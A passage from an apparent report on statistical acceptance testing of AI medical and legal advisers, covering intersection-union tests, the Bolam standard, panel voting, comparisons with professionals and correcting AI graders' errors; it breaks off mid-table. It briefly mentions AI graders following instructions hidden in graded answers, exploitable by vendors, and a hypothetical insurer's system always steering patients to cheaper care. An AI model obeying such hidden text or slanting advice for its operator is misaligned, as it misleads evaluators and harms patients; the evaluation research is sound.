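A clinic that wants to satisfy everyone can test the system against each camp's criterion and accept it only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proposed it for factory products that must meet several standards at once. Its example was upholstery fabric, for which an American specification set nine standards for properties including breaking strength, colourfastness and resistance to fire.

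Testing several claims usually requires a stricter threshold for each one. The ten listed rubrics needed $200 each because a bad system could be accepted by passing any one of them. An intersection-union test accepts a system only if it passes every camp's test, so it needs no such correction. An unacceptable system fails at least one camp's criterion too often, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that camp's test. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well can only lower its chance of acceptance. This argument holds however the results under different criteria are related, so nobody has to model the relationship. Berger thought it would be very difficult to write down a realistic joint model even for nine measurements of fabric.

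Berger also showed that the clinic can't usually relax the individual tests. The worst case is a system that narrowly fails one standard and does very well on all the others. It passes the other tests almost every time, so its chance of acceptance is close to the full 5%.

Requiring a system to pass every test leads to more false rejections. If a good system has a 95% chance of passing each of five tests, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ = 0.774). It passes more often if the same answers tend to fail under several criteria. With the 181-case plan, a system that fails 1% of cases under each of five criteria passes all five tests about 83% of the time. The clinic can raise this to 95% by grading 234 cases, 53 more than before, and allowing six failures per criterion. Graders must mark every case under all five criteria.

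A more serious objection is that the rule gives every camp a veto. A camp that rejects all medical advice from machines would block every system, however good. The clinic therefore has to decide which camps to include, and Berger's argument doesn't help with that decision.

### When no answer satisfies both camps

Some criteria conflict so directly that even a perfect system would fail one of them. Suppose that on a share d of cases, no possible answer satisfies both camps. Whatever the system answers in such a case, at least one camp rejects it. If f₁ and f₂ are the system's failure rates under the two criteria, each of these cases adds to f₁, to f₂ or to both, so

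f₁ + f₂ ≥ d.

If no answer satisfies both camps on a share d of cases, their failure rates add up to at least d, so at least one camp rejects d/2 or more of the answers. If d is 6%, one camp rejects at least 3%, and no system can reach a 98% pass rate with both. If d is 10% or more, no system can have a failure rate under 5% with both, so any acceptance by an intersection-union test with that limit is an error. If there are three camps and no answer to these cases satisfies more than one of them, at least one camp's failure rate is 2d/3 or more.

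This limit comes from the questions and the criteria, so no system can get below it. A system can reach it by making no other mistakes and dividing the conflicting cases evenly, but may still struggle to pass. With d at 6%, such a system fails 3% of cases by each criterion, which is within the 5% the clinic allows. But it passes both 181-case tests only about 13% of the time, and the clinic would need to grade roughly 1,250 cases for it to pass 95% of the time.

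The size of d is hard to measure. The rate at which experts disagree about existing answers is a poor guide, because a different answer might have satisfied them all. For example, the two doctors who disagree about the child's ear infection might both accept an answer that suggests asking for a prescription now and using it only if the child is no better in two days. A compromise is harder to find for the young man with chest pain, who either goes to hospital tonight or doesn't. A clinic could ask one expert from each camp to write an answer together for each of a few hundred cases, and count the cases where they can't agree on one. The result would probably overstate d, since the pair may have missed an answer that would have worked.

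A program that can only answer yes or no cannot compromise between people who disagree. In the social media comments used in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), two people who rated the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9% of the time. If d is 35.9% for two people, any program must contradict at least one of them on half of those disputed comments or more, which is about 18% of all comments. Gordon and colleagues conclude that no classifier can make every user happy and that somebody has to choose whose views it follows.

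### Answers that a responsible body would accept

English courts have long had to judge professionals whose colleagues disagree about what they should have done. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. According to *A responsible body of medical men*, an article from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, a distinguished psychiatrist called the decision not to restrain the patient by hand "foolhardy", while other experts said the doctor had acted appropriately. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if another body of opinion disagrees.

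*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) shows how far this protection extends. A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him, and he later died. The central question was whether a competent doctor who had attended would have put a tube into his airway. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in a Singapore law journal, reports that five experts said any competent doctor would have done so, and three said it would not have been appropriate. The trial judge had some sympathy with the five but held that he could not choose between respectable bodies of opinion. The family lost, although a majority vote of the experts would have favoured them.

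The House of Lords upheld the decision but narrowed the rule. A judge may disregard a body of expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though the court expected this to happen very seldom. In one of the two examples it referred to, a doctor had not given penicillin to a patient with infected skin, although he knew the bacteria could cause septicaemia. Distinguished doctors testified they would have done the same, but he was still found negligent. The other example concerned a practice among lawyers, and *The Bolam Test Lives On* suggests that judges feel more able to condemn the habits of their own profession.

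A clinic could adapt this standard by failing an answer only if no responsible group of professionals would accept it. The rule removes the d/2 problem, because either doctor's answer about the ear infection would pass. It is also fairer to human professionals. The competent professional who had almost no chance of passing under the 181-case plan would nearly always pass if one school of thought accepted the answers that another rejected.

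However, if the clinic applies the rule by accepting any answer that at least one grader accepts, adding graders makes the test more lenient, whereas it normally makes a test more accurate. If each grader overlooks one unacceptable answer in five, the chance that at least one of three graders overlooks a given unacceptable answer is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A system with a true failure rate of 5% then appears to have a rate of 2.6% and has about an even chance of passing. With ten graders, it would almost always pass.

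The second half of the legal rule suggests a remedy. A grader who accepts an answer that others reject could read their objections and either change the grade or give a reason for keeping it, and a separate group could check whether the reason is sound. A grader who had missed a dangerous dose would change the grade. This takes more time, but the group only needs to examine answers on which graders disagree.

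The standard also needs an addition for advice. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court restated its 2015 ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* that professional practice does not settle what a doctor must tell a patient about risks. Doctors must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments, but professional practice governs which alternatives count as reasonable. The court's press summary gives an example in which a doctor, with support from a responsible body of opinion, considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable. The doctor must discuss those four and their risks, as well as the option of no treatment if that is reasonable, but need not mention the other six. An AI system could therefore recommend a reasonable treatment and still give advice that falls short of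 the legal standard.

The test may be too lenient. The legal standard decides whether a professional must pay for harm in one case, and a clinic choosing a system may reasonably expect more than the absence of negligence. The 5% limit also looks much too generous when a failure is an answer that no responsible professional would give. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are this bad, the clinic would need 299 answers in a row without a failure.

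Checking answers one at a time can also miss a pattern. Suppose an insurer's system recommends waiting at home whenever any respected school of medical opinion would allow it, because hospital visits cost the insurer money. Every answer passes, although few doctors would choose the cheaper option every time. A system could also tell a parent in the morning to start antibiotics and in the evening to wait, and both answers would pass.

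According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of an expert group's legal statement, the Bolam test still applies to clinical negligence claims involving AI. But that concerns professionals who use AI, and does not make Bolam the right standard for approving a system. Mondaq's *AI medical diagnosis and liability when something goes wrong* argues that the law should perhaps demand more of a system that makes better decisions than doctors do. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* raises the difficulty that judges can hardly check the logic of advice whose reasons people can't understand. The clinic can avoid this by asking human graders for their own reasons for accepting an answer, but that checks the advice and not the system's reasoning.

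### Votes and juries

A panel can also decide each answer by majority vote, which gives a clear result. If the clinic draws a new panel at random for each answer, the failure rate is also well defined. But even a large minority can lose almost all its influence. Suppose a third of experts object to 15% of a system's answers and the rest accept every answer. If one randomly chosen expert marks each answer, the failure rate is 5%, and the system has a 4.9% chance of passing. With panels of three, a disputed answer fails only when at least two of the three belong to the minority, so the failure rate falls to 3.9% and the chance of passing rises to 16%. With panels of twelve, the failure rate is 1% and the system passes 96% of the time. The larger panels give more consistent verdicts because they nearly always side with the majority of experts.

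*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data for AI, describes majority voting as a main source of discrimination in this work because it treats disagreement as noise. The problem can be worst when the minority knows the most about the question. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, cites research arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong about a statement when members of the group the statement targets are a minority of the annotators. A medical panel might similarly outvote the only member who treats the disease it is judging.

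Gordon and colleagues' method, jury learning, lets the user choose whose votes count. They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of about 17,000, to predict how each person in the pool would rate a new comment. The user specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries of that makeup from the pool, predicts every juror's rating and reports the verdict of the median jury. The user can also change the makeup by subject, perhaps giving women more seats when a comment concerns women's issues.

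Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and compared the verdicts of 16 of these juries with those of a standard classifier. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the verdicts, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more. If changing the panel had the same effect on the clinic's 181 answers, about 25 verdicts would change.

Weighting the votes produces a compromise only when there are many camps, or when people within a camp also differ. If there are two camps and each votes as a bloc, the camp with at least seven of the twelve seats wins every vote on which they differ. If each camp holds six, the rule for ties decides. Moving a single seat can therefore change the system's failure rate from one camp's figure to the other's.

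Two recent proposals give smaller groups more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree, trains a model for each group and takes a majority vote of the models, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules that people seem to follow when they label content unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged content the majority had labelled safe. The paper suggests adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. Because these rules can only make content count as less safe, each one works like a veto. An acceptance test that used them would again have the high rejection rate of an intersection-union test.

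Predicted jury votes are also probably least reliable for the dissenters whose views the method is meant to include. Gordon and colleagues' model predicted individual jurors much better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 points against 1.05 on a scale from 0 to 4. But *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that several such methods were more accurate for people who agreed with others, while the amount of data a person had contributed made no significant difference. A clinic with 181 answers can avoid this problem by asking real experts.

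Gordon and colleagues warn that a user can leave out a relevant group, deliberately or not, and that an organisation may use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. An acceptance test should require this at a minimum, since a pass means little to a buyer who doesn't know who voted. The clinic should also fix the seats before it sees any results, because choosing them afterwards amounts to choosing the rubric afterwards.

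### A verdict for each criterion

The clinic can also keep the criteria separate and report a verdict on each. It might report that 3 of the system's 181 answers failed by the criterion of doctors who favour immediate antibiotics, so the system passed that test, and that 11 failed by the criterion of doctors who favour waiting, so it failed that one. Each verdict applies only to its own criterion and has its own chance of error. Together they form a profile of the system, but they don't establish whether it is acceptable overall.

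A profile preserves information that a single score loses. An average rejection rate of 8% can come from scattered slips, or from a third of experts rejecting 24% of the answers while the rest reject none. A buyer from that third should avoid the second kind of system. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting how evaluators' judgments are distributed and keeping information about who the evaluators are, because a single combined score hides their disagreement just as a majority label does. But reporting a distribution without setting an acceptance limit does not certify a system under any criterion.

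The chance of error depends on how people use the profile. A clinic that has always favoured waiting reads only one verdict, and a system with a 5% failure rate by that criterion has a 4.9% chance of wrongly passing. But a vendor may check five verdicts and advertise any that is a pass. Reporting the best result from five versions of a rubric creates the same problem, and the same remedy works here, which is to limit the chance of error to 1% for each verdict. The clinic can also require vendors to publish all the verdicts.

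The main objection to publishing separate verdicts is that somebody still has to make one decision. A regulator either allows a product on the market or doesn't, and a hospital usually buys one system for all its departments. Patients rarely choose the system that advises them, and few could say which school of paediatrics they follow, so separate verdicts only pass their choice to somebody else.

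Separate verdicts are most useful when a system can adapt to its user. The d/2 limit applies only if the same answer has to satisfy both camps. If the system knows which policy on ear infections a clinic follows, it can give the answer that clinic's doctors would accept, and both failure rates can be close to zero. Gordon and colleagues suggest something similar, with a jury that reflects how a particular patient weighs quality of life when choosing between treatments. To test such a system, the tester would have to run it once under each policy and mark each set of answers by the matching criterion. With two policies, the clinic's plan would need 362 answers instead of 181.

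## Can comparison with human professionals replace an agreed standard?

All the tests so far have needed at least one written criterion. Comparison with professionals seems to avoid this because nobody has to define good advice. A doctor and the AI system answer the same patient's question, and an expert reads both answers without knowing who wrote which. The system passes if experts like its answers more than the doctor's, or only slightly less.

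Comparing the system with human professionals has an advantage over the 181-case plan, which even a competent professional would almost certainly fail. In a comparison, the same graders judge the professional's answers and the system's, so strict grading counts against both.

### No more than a little worse

No sample can show that two failure rates are exactly equal. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are close either, because small samples rarely find one. If a doctor fails 2 of 20 cases and a system fails 5 of 20, the difference is not significant, but the system may still be much worse.

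Testers use a non-inferiority test instead. They choose a margin, the largest shortfall they will tolerate, and the system passes only if the results show, at the stated confidence, that its shortfall is smaller. If doctors fail 10% of cases and the margin is 5 points, a system that fails 15% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance of passing a system with failure rate p against professionals with failure rate q, the number of cases needed on each side is about

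n = 6.18 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (m − (p − q))²,

where m is the margin and 6.18 comes from the two error rates. The table gives the results when professionals fail 10% of cases.

| Margin | System also fails 10% | System fails 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 445 | 206 |
| 3 points | 1,237 | 405 |
| 2 points | 2,782 | 632 |
| 1 point | 11,129 | 1,124 |

With a 5-point margin and equal failure rates, experts must grade 890 answers. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly 150 hours, compared with about 30 for the 181-case plan. Giving the AI system and the professionals the same questions reduces the number of answers needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. If half of each side's failures are on questions the other side also fails, about 250 questions, or 500 answers, are enough.

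The margin is a judgment, and experts can dispute it just as they dispute the criteria. With a 5-point margin, a system can pass even if it fails almost 50% more often than the doctors. A doctor who worries most about missed heart conditions will want a smaller margin than one who worries about patients waiting weeks for an appointment.

### Replacing one expert on a panel

When a system gives a verdict, such as "hospital" or "home", instead of an explanation, the tester can check whether it could replace one expert on a panel without increasing disagreement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror describe the best-known test of this kind in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It is meant for AI models that label data, but it would work for triage too. They ask for at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

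Suppose the panel has three doctors. The tester sets the first doctor aside and, for each case, counts how many of the other two agree with the system and how many agree with the first doctor. Whichever has more agreement gets a point, and a tie gives both a point. The system beats this doctor if its share of points is significantly higher than the doctor's share minus an allowance. The tester repeats this for the other two doctors and passes the system if it beats at least half of the panel.

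Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 20 percentage points for experts, to reflect the cost of human work. A system that earns points on 75% of cases could therefore beat a doctor who earns them on 90%, given enough cases. In their experiments with six AI models, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. A model can pass overall and still do poorly on part of the task. On images of skin lesions, one model beat all six annotators overall, but the models that did well at judging colours struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which are also signs of melanoma.

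A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), tests the panel as a whole. It draws three human verdicts on each case, replaces one at random with the system's verdict, and compares how well the two panels agree, using Krippendorff's alpha. The system passes if the results show that the replacement lowers alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human panel's alpha. The allowed drop is therefore larger when the experts agree less. The Thai bar examiners had an alpha of 0.75 on two questions, which would allow a drop of 0.025, and an alpha of 0.36 on all three, which would allow a drop of 0.064.

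Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and 35% of the combinations passed the test with a standard prompt. One image dataset had independently established labels, so they could check the test's decisions. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Without a known right answer, a pass is harder to interpret. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a system that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the humans (alpha) fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, inconsistent experts make it hard for any system to pass.

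Both tests also favour a system that sides with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are categorical, the ideal system for their test always returns the panel's majority verdict. Suppose that on some type of question two thirds of doctors favour one answer and a third favour another. A randomly chosen expert would then agree with a randomly chosen doctor 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9), but would agree 67% of the time with a system that always gives the majority answer. The system therefore scores 11 points higher than the average doctor, even with no more medical knowledge.

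Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators. On conversations rated for safety, four models passed when all annotators were pooled. Only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. Requiring a pass in every group is again an intersection-union test, so the tester still has to decide which groups to include.

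### Judging whole pieces of work

Advice usually takes the form of text, and experts can compare two texts without marking either against a rubric. The largest comparison of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled work by a professional and by AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

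The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In updated results with newer models, the best reached roughly 74%. Both figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 60%.

A win rate also counts all losses equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's work. Experts rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5's win rate was 39%, this would be at most about 2% of all its work. For a medical adviser, that figure may matter more than the win rate. We can't compare it with the professionals' own rate of catastrophic work, because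 the experts rated only GPT-5's losses.

Later users of these tasks have changed the comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) kept the professionals' work as the reference but used an AI model as the judge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, publishes an adapted version with Elo ratings, a system used to rank chess players by their game results. It places GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would be expected to win about 44% of direct comparisons. A buyer can see from that gap which model did better, but not whether either is as good as a professional.

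The company Vals AI uses a rubric to compare legal AI products with lawyers. According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, the lawyers in Vals AI's first study did best at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings. AI did better at summarising documents and answering questions about them. For its October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research, Vals AI put 200 questions on American law to four AI products and to lawyers from a US firm, who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

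Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of cited sources 40%, and clarity and form 10%. The AI products beat the lawyers on all three, so different weights would not reverse the result, though different criteria might. Vals AI believes the lawyers lost marks because their short, direct answers left out elements of the reference answers, which law firms had written. A client who wants a quick decision might prefer the shorter answer.

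The published scores also leave out some products. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores will overstate how well legal AI products perform in general. A regulator could prevent this by requiring vendors to commit to publication before the test. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, most of the questions seem to have a single answer, and few are open-ended or interpretive. Lawyers are least likely to disagree about single-answer questions.

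### Preferences include the graders' criteria

An expert who prefers one answer to another is applying a criterion, even if nobody has written it down. Suppose a system sends every young man with chest pain to hospital, while the doctors in the comparison advise rest and watching for symptoms. Such disputed choices arise in 30% of the cases, and on the rest the system and the doctors are equally good. If two thirds of the graders favour the more cautious advice, the system wins 55% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67). If only a third do, it wins 45% with the same answers.

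The GDPval experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement must be error. But physicians often disagree even when they apply a single written criterion, as in HealthBench, so there is no reason to expect disputes to disappear when the criteria are left out.

Without written criteria, it is also harder to tell what a preference is based on. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a prompt that stressed checking the layout and correctness of its files, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, which equals the margin in the first row of the non-inferiority table. Good presentation has some value, but a patient might not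 accept a less reliable dose in exchange for neater advice.

An answer's style can also reveal its source to a blinded grader. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but warn that experts may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders could mark such answers down because they distrust AI, or up because they admire it. Rewriting all the answers in one style would hide their origin, but it could also change the advice they give.

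### Which professional?

"As good as a professional" could refer to the average professional, to the least competent one still fit to practise, or to whatever help people would otherwise get. Suppose a system gives unacceptable advice to 18% of tenants. The table shows how it would fare against three baselines in a test with 445 cases per side and a 5-point margin.

| Baseline | Failure rate of the baseline | System's chance of passing |
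|---|---|---|
| Average housing lawyer | 10% | 0.2% |
| Lawyer who is only just competent | 20% | 85% |
| Tenants with no adviser | 45% | Almost 100% |

There are reasonable arguments for all three baselines. A law firm replacing its own lawyers should use the first, since its clients would otherwise get an average lawyer. A body that licenses lawyers might prefer the second, because the profession lets such people practise. A charity serving tenants who can't afford a lawyer could argue for the third. But a system approved as better than nothing may end up advising people who would otherwise have seen a lawyer.

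Published comparisons also use different baselines. The professionals in GDPval had at least four years' experience, with an average of 14, and had passed an interview and a quiz. Vals AI describes its baseline as the work of the average lawyer, although the firm that supplied the lawyers chose people experienced in legal research. In the largest medical trial below, the baseline was the care patients would otherwise have received from Kenyan clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. The trial compared these officers with colleagues who also had an AI tool.

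Professionals can also share a fault with the system. In that trial, unaided clinicians correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for only 46% of the feverish patients they saw. With the AI tool the figure was 42%, and the difference was not significant. A system that matched the clinicians would get antibiotic treatment wrong for more than half of these patients.

### What patients' outcomes can add

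Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult that reads clinicians' notes during a visit and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

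Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and followed the patients for 14 days. An expert panel rated the records of 2,000 visits and found that officers with the tool were considerably more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed in 2.2% of the tool group's patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

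The same trial can therefore be summarised as improving clinicians' decisions, as rated by experts, or as leaving patient outcomes unchanged. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the work, reports the experts' ratings in its headline and the unchanged patient outcomes below it.

Agweyu and colleagues caution against concluding even that the tool did no harm, because they had not set a non-inferiority margin beforehand. Their adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which would satisfy a margin of five more per 1,000. A simple comparison of the raw rates, ignoring differences between clinicians, ranges from about four fewer to seven more, which would not. Anyone setting the margin and method now could pick them to get the result they wanted,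 just as a clinic can by revising its rubric after seeing the failures.

Rare harms are even harder to compare. Only 31 patients in the trial died or went to hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A count of deaths and hospital admissions could also easily miss a case like the one Michigan Public (2026) describes, in which a clinical officer credits the tool with prompting her to find an infant's heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day.

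Measuring outcomes also requires judgment. In this trial, experts decided which patients counted as treatment failures. Fourteen days is too short to show many later effects, and counting treatment failures leaves out the spread of resistant bacteria, which is one reason to delay antibiotics for a child with an ear infection. Legal outcomes are an even weaker guide, since a tenant can follow good advice and lose the case. For the patient deciding on another round of chemotherapy, doctors would first have to agree whether to count extra weeks of life or time spent at home.

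## Can AI graders take the place of expert graders?

Most of the remedies so far need more expert marks. Restarting on fresh cases uses up marks, and a comparison with professionals can need hundreds of them. An AI grader, a language model that applies a rubric to another system's answers, could mark thousands of answers in a day. A doctor who takes ten minutes per answer would need 833 hours to mark 5,000.

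The clinic can't just replace the doctor with an AI grader, though, because even modest grading errors can change the result of its 181-case plan.

### What grading errors do to the failure rate

An AI grader can go wrong in two ways. Its detection rate D is the share of unacceptable answers that it fails, and its false-alarm rate F is the share of acceptable answers that it fails. If the system's true failure rate is p, then

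observed failure rate = p · D + (1 − p) · F.

Suppose the grader fails 90% of bad answers (D) and 5% of good ones (F). A system that actually fails in 1% of cases then appears to fail in 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and a system that actually fails in 5% of cases appears to fail in about 9.3%. Most of the failures the grader reports for the better system are false alarms, and that system would pass the 181-case plan only 1.7% of the time.

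Solving the formula for p undoes the distortion:

p = (observed failure rate − F) / (D − F).

An observed rate of 9.25% gives a corrected rate of (9.25 − 5)/0.85, or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

The clinic still needs experts to estimate D and F, because both rates compare the AI grader's verdicts with an expert's. Suppose experts grade 200 random answers from a system that fails in 5% of cases, and they fail ten. If the AI grader fails nine of those ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The other 190 answers give the false-alarm rate only to within about three percentage points. An error that large can badly distort the corrected failure rate. If the clinic assumes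 5% false alarms when the true rate is 2%, it will estimate a failure rate of 1.6% for a system that fails in 5% of cases. If the true false-alarm rate is 8%, it will estimate 4.5% for a system that fails in 1%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, the false-alarm rate for one catalogue was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader of customer-transaction agents caught about a fifth of the defects. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover a failure rate from a grader that raises no flags. The result also becomes unstable whenever D and F are close together, since the formula divides by their difference (*Bias and Uncertainty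 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A clinic could use fewer expert marks by reusing the rates it measured on an earlier system's answers, but only if the AI grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new system's answers.

### How AI graders do on medical and legal rubrics

A 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate are generous assumptions for an AI grader. If we treat one HealthBench physician's marks as the truth and score a second physician against them, the second detects about 51% of the failures and raises false alarms on about 15% of the acceptable replies, by a rough calculation from the physicians' pass rate and their disagreement.

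AI graders come close to this standard in medicine. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, compared AI graders with physicians on 52 cases from the original. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight, and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested graders on 82,500 rubric decisions about Chinese clinical answers. A small model trained for grading scored 0.83 on a similar measure, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.76. Every grader tested agreed better with a group of 90 mostly junior physicians than with a group of 45 more senior ones, so a grader's measured accuracy depends partly on which physicians it is compared with.

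Overall agreement with experts can hide a grader's strong bias toward marking criteria as met or unmet. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tests five AI graders on 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already marked. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of the items. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 percentage points lower, and the largest open models were too lenient. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time without detecting a single failure, so the paper checks met and unmet criteria separately. Accuracy also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five AI graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a grader on each criterion.

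In law, AI graders agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. On the law and finance tasks collected by Akyürek and colleagues, two AI graders agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. A third AI grader reached 0.54. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI grader agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59.

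Equal agreement is not enough to justify replacing the experts, because an AI grader can make different kinds of errors. Five lawyers probably have somewhat different blind spots, whereas one AI grader has the same blind spot on all 5,000 answers. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* found that AI graders were looser than lawyers because they confused similar legal concepts. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), they also mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Nagl lists studies in which AI graders favoured long answers or followed instructions hidden in the answer they were grading, and a vendor could exploit either weakness.

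Nagl found that task-specific rubrics improve AI graders' agreement with human graders more than anything else does. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), however, clarifying rubrics without new human labels made AI graders agree more with each other, but no more with humans. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using AI graders for feedback and benchmarks, and as assistants to an examiner when a student's credit is at stake. Nobody seems to have tested how AI graders treat defensible answers that depart from the model solution. German examination law forbids examiners to mark such answers as wrong.

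### Many AI marks, corrected by a few expert marks

A clinic that wants to use AI marks anyway can build the correction into an acceptance test. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) proposed a method in which experts mark a small random set of answers and the AI grader marks both that set and a much larger one. The clinic uses the small set to estimate D and F, which convert its 5% limit into an observed rate of 9.25%. The method then lowers the pass mark further to allow for uncertainty in the two estimates.

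For the clinic this works badly. With 200 expert marks and unlimited AI marks, the method's approximate formula gives a system with a 1% failure rate about a 59% chance of passing. The 181-case plan passes the same system 96% of the time without an AI grader. The method uses the expert marks only to measure the grader's accuracy, not to estimate the system's failure rate directly. Feng, Shen and colleagues derived the condition under which their test beats expert marks alone. With a 5% limit and a system that fails in 1% of cases, the grader would have to detect more than 96% of failures even if it raised no false alarms. The method does better where failures are common. Most of the published simulations used a limit of 25%, and there a grader with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would help with a system that fails in 15% of cases. The method's protection against false acceptance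 is also only approximate, and the approximation is worst when failures are rare.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the expert marks. Suppose the AI grader fails 9.3% of 5,000 answers. Experts mark a random 400 answers of the same kind and fail 5%, while the AI grader fails 9.5% of those 400. The grader is 4.5 percentage points too strict on those 400, so subtracting 4.5 from 9.3 gives an estimate that experts would fail 4.8% of answers. The estimate is right on average however bad the grader is, and the clinic doesn't have to estimate D and F.

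The estimate's precision depends on how often the expert and the AI grader differ. A grader with rates of 90% and 5% differs from the experts on about 5% of answers, while a good system gets only 1% of answers wrong. For such a system, the simple version would need nearly five times as many expert marks to match the precision of a plain expert sample. PPI++, a refinement, therefore multiplies the AI part of the calculation by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here the best weight is about 0.48 for a system that gets 5% of answers wrong and 0.15 for one that gets 1% wrong, so the AI grader's marks should count for little when the system is good.

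The table gives the factor by which the best weight and unlimited AI marks would reduce the number of expert marks needed for a given precision. A factor of 2 would halve that number.

| AI grader | System fails 1% | System fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
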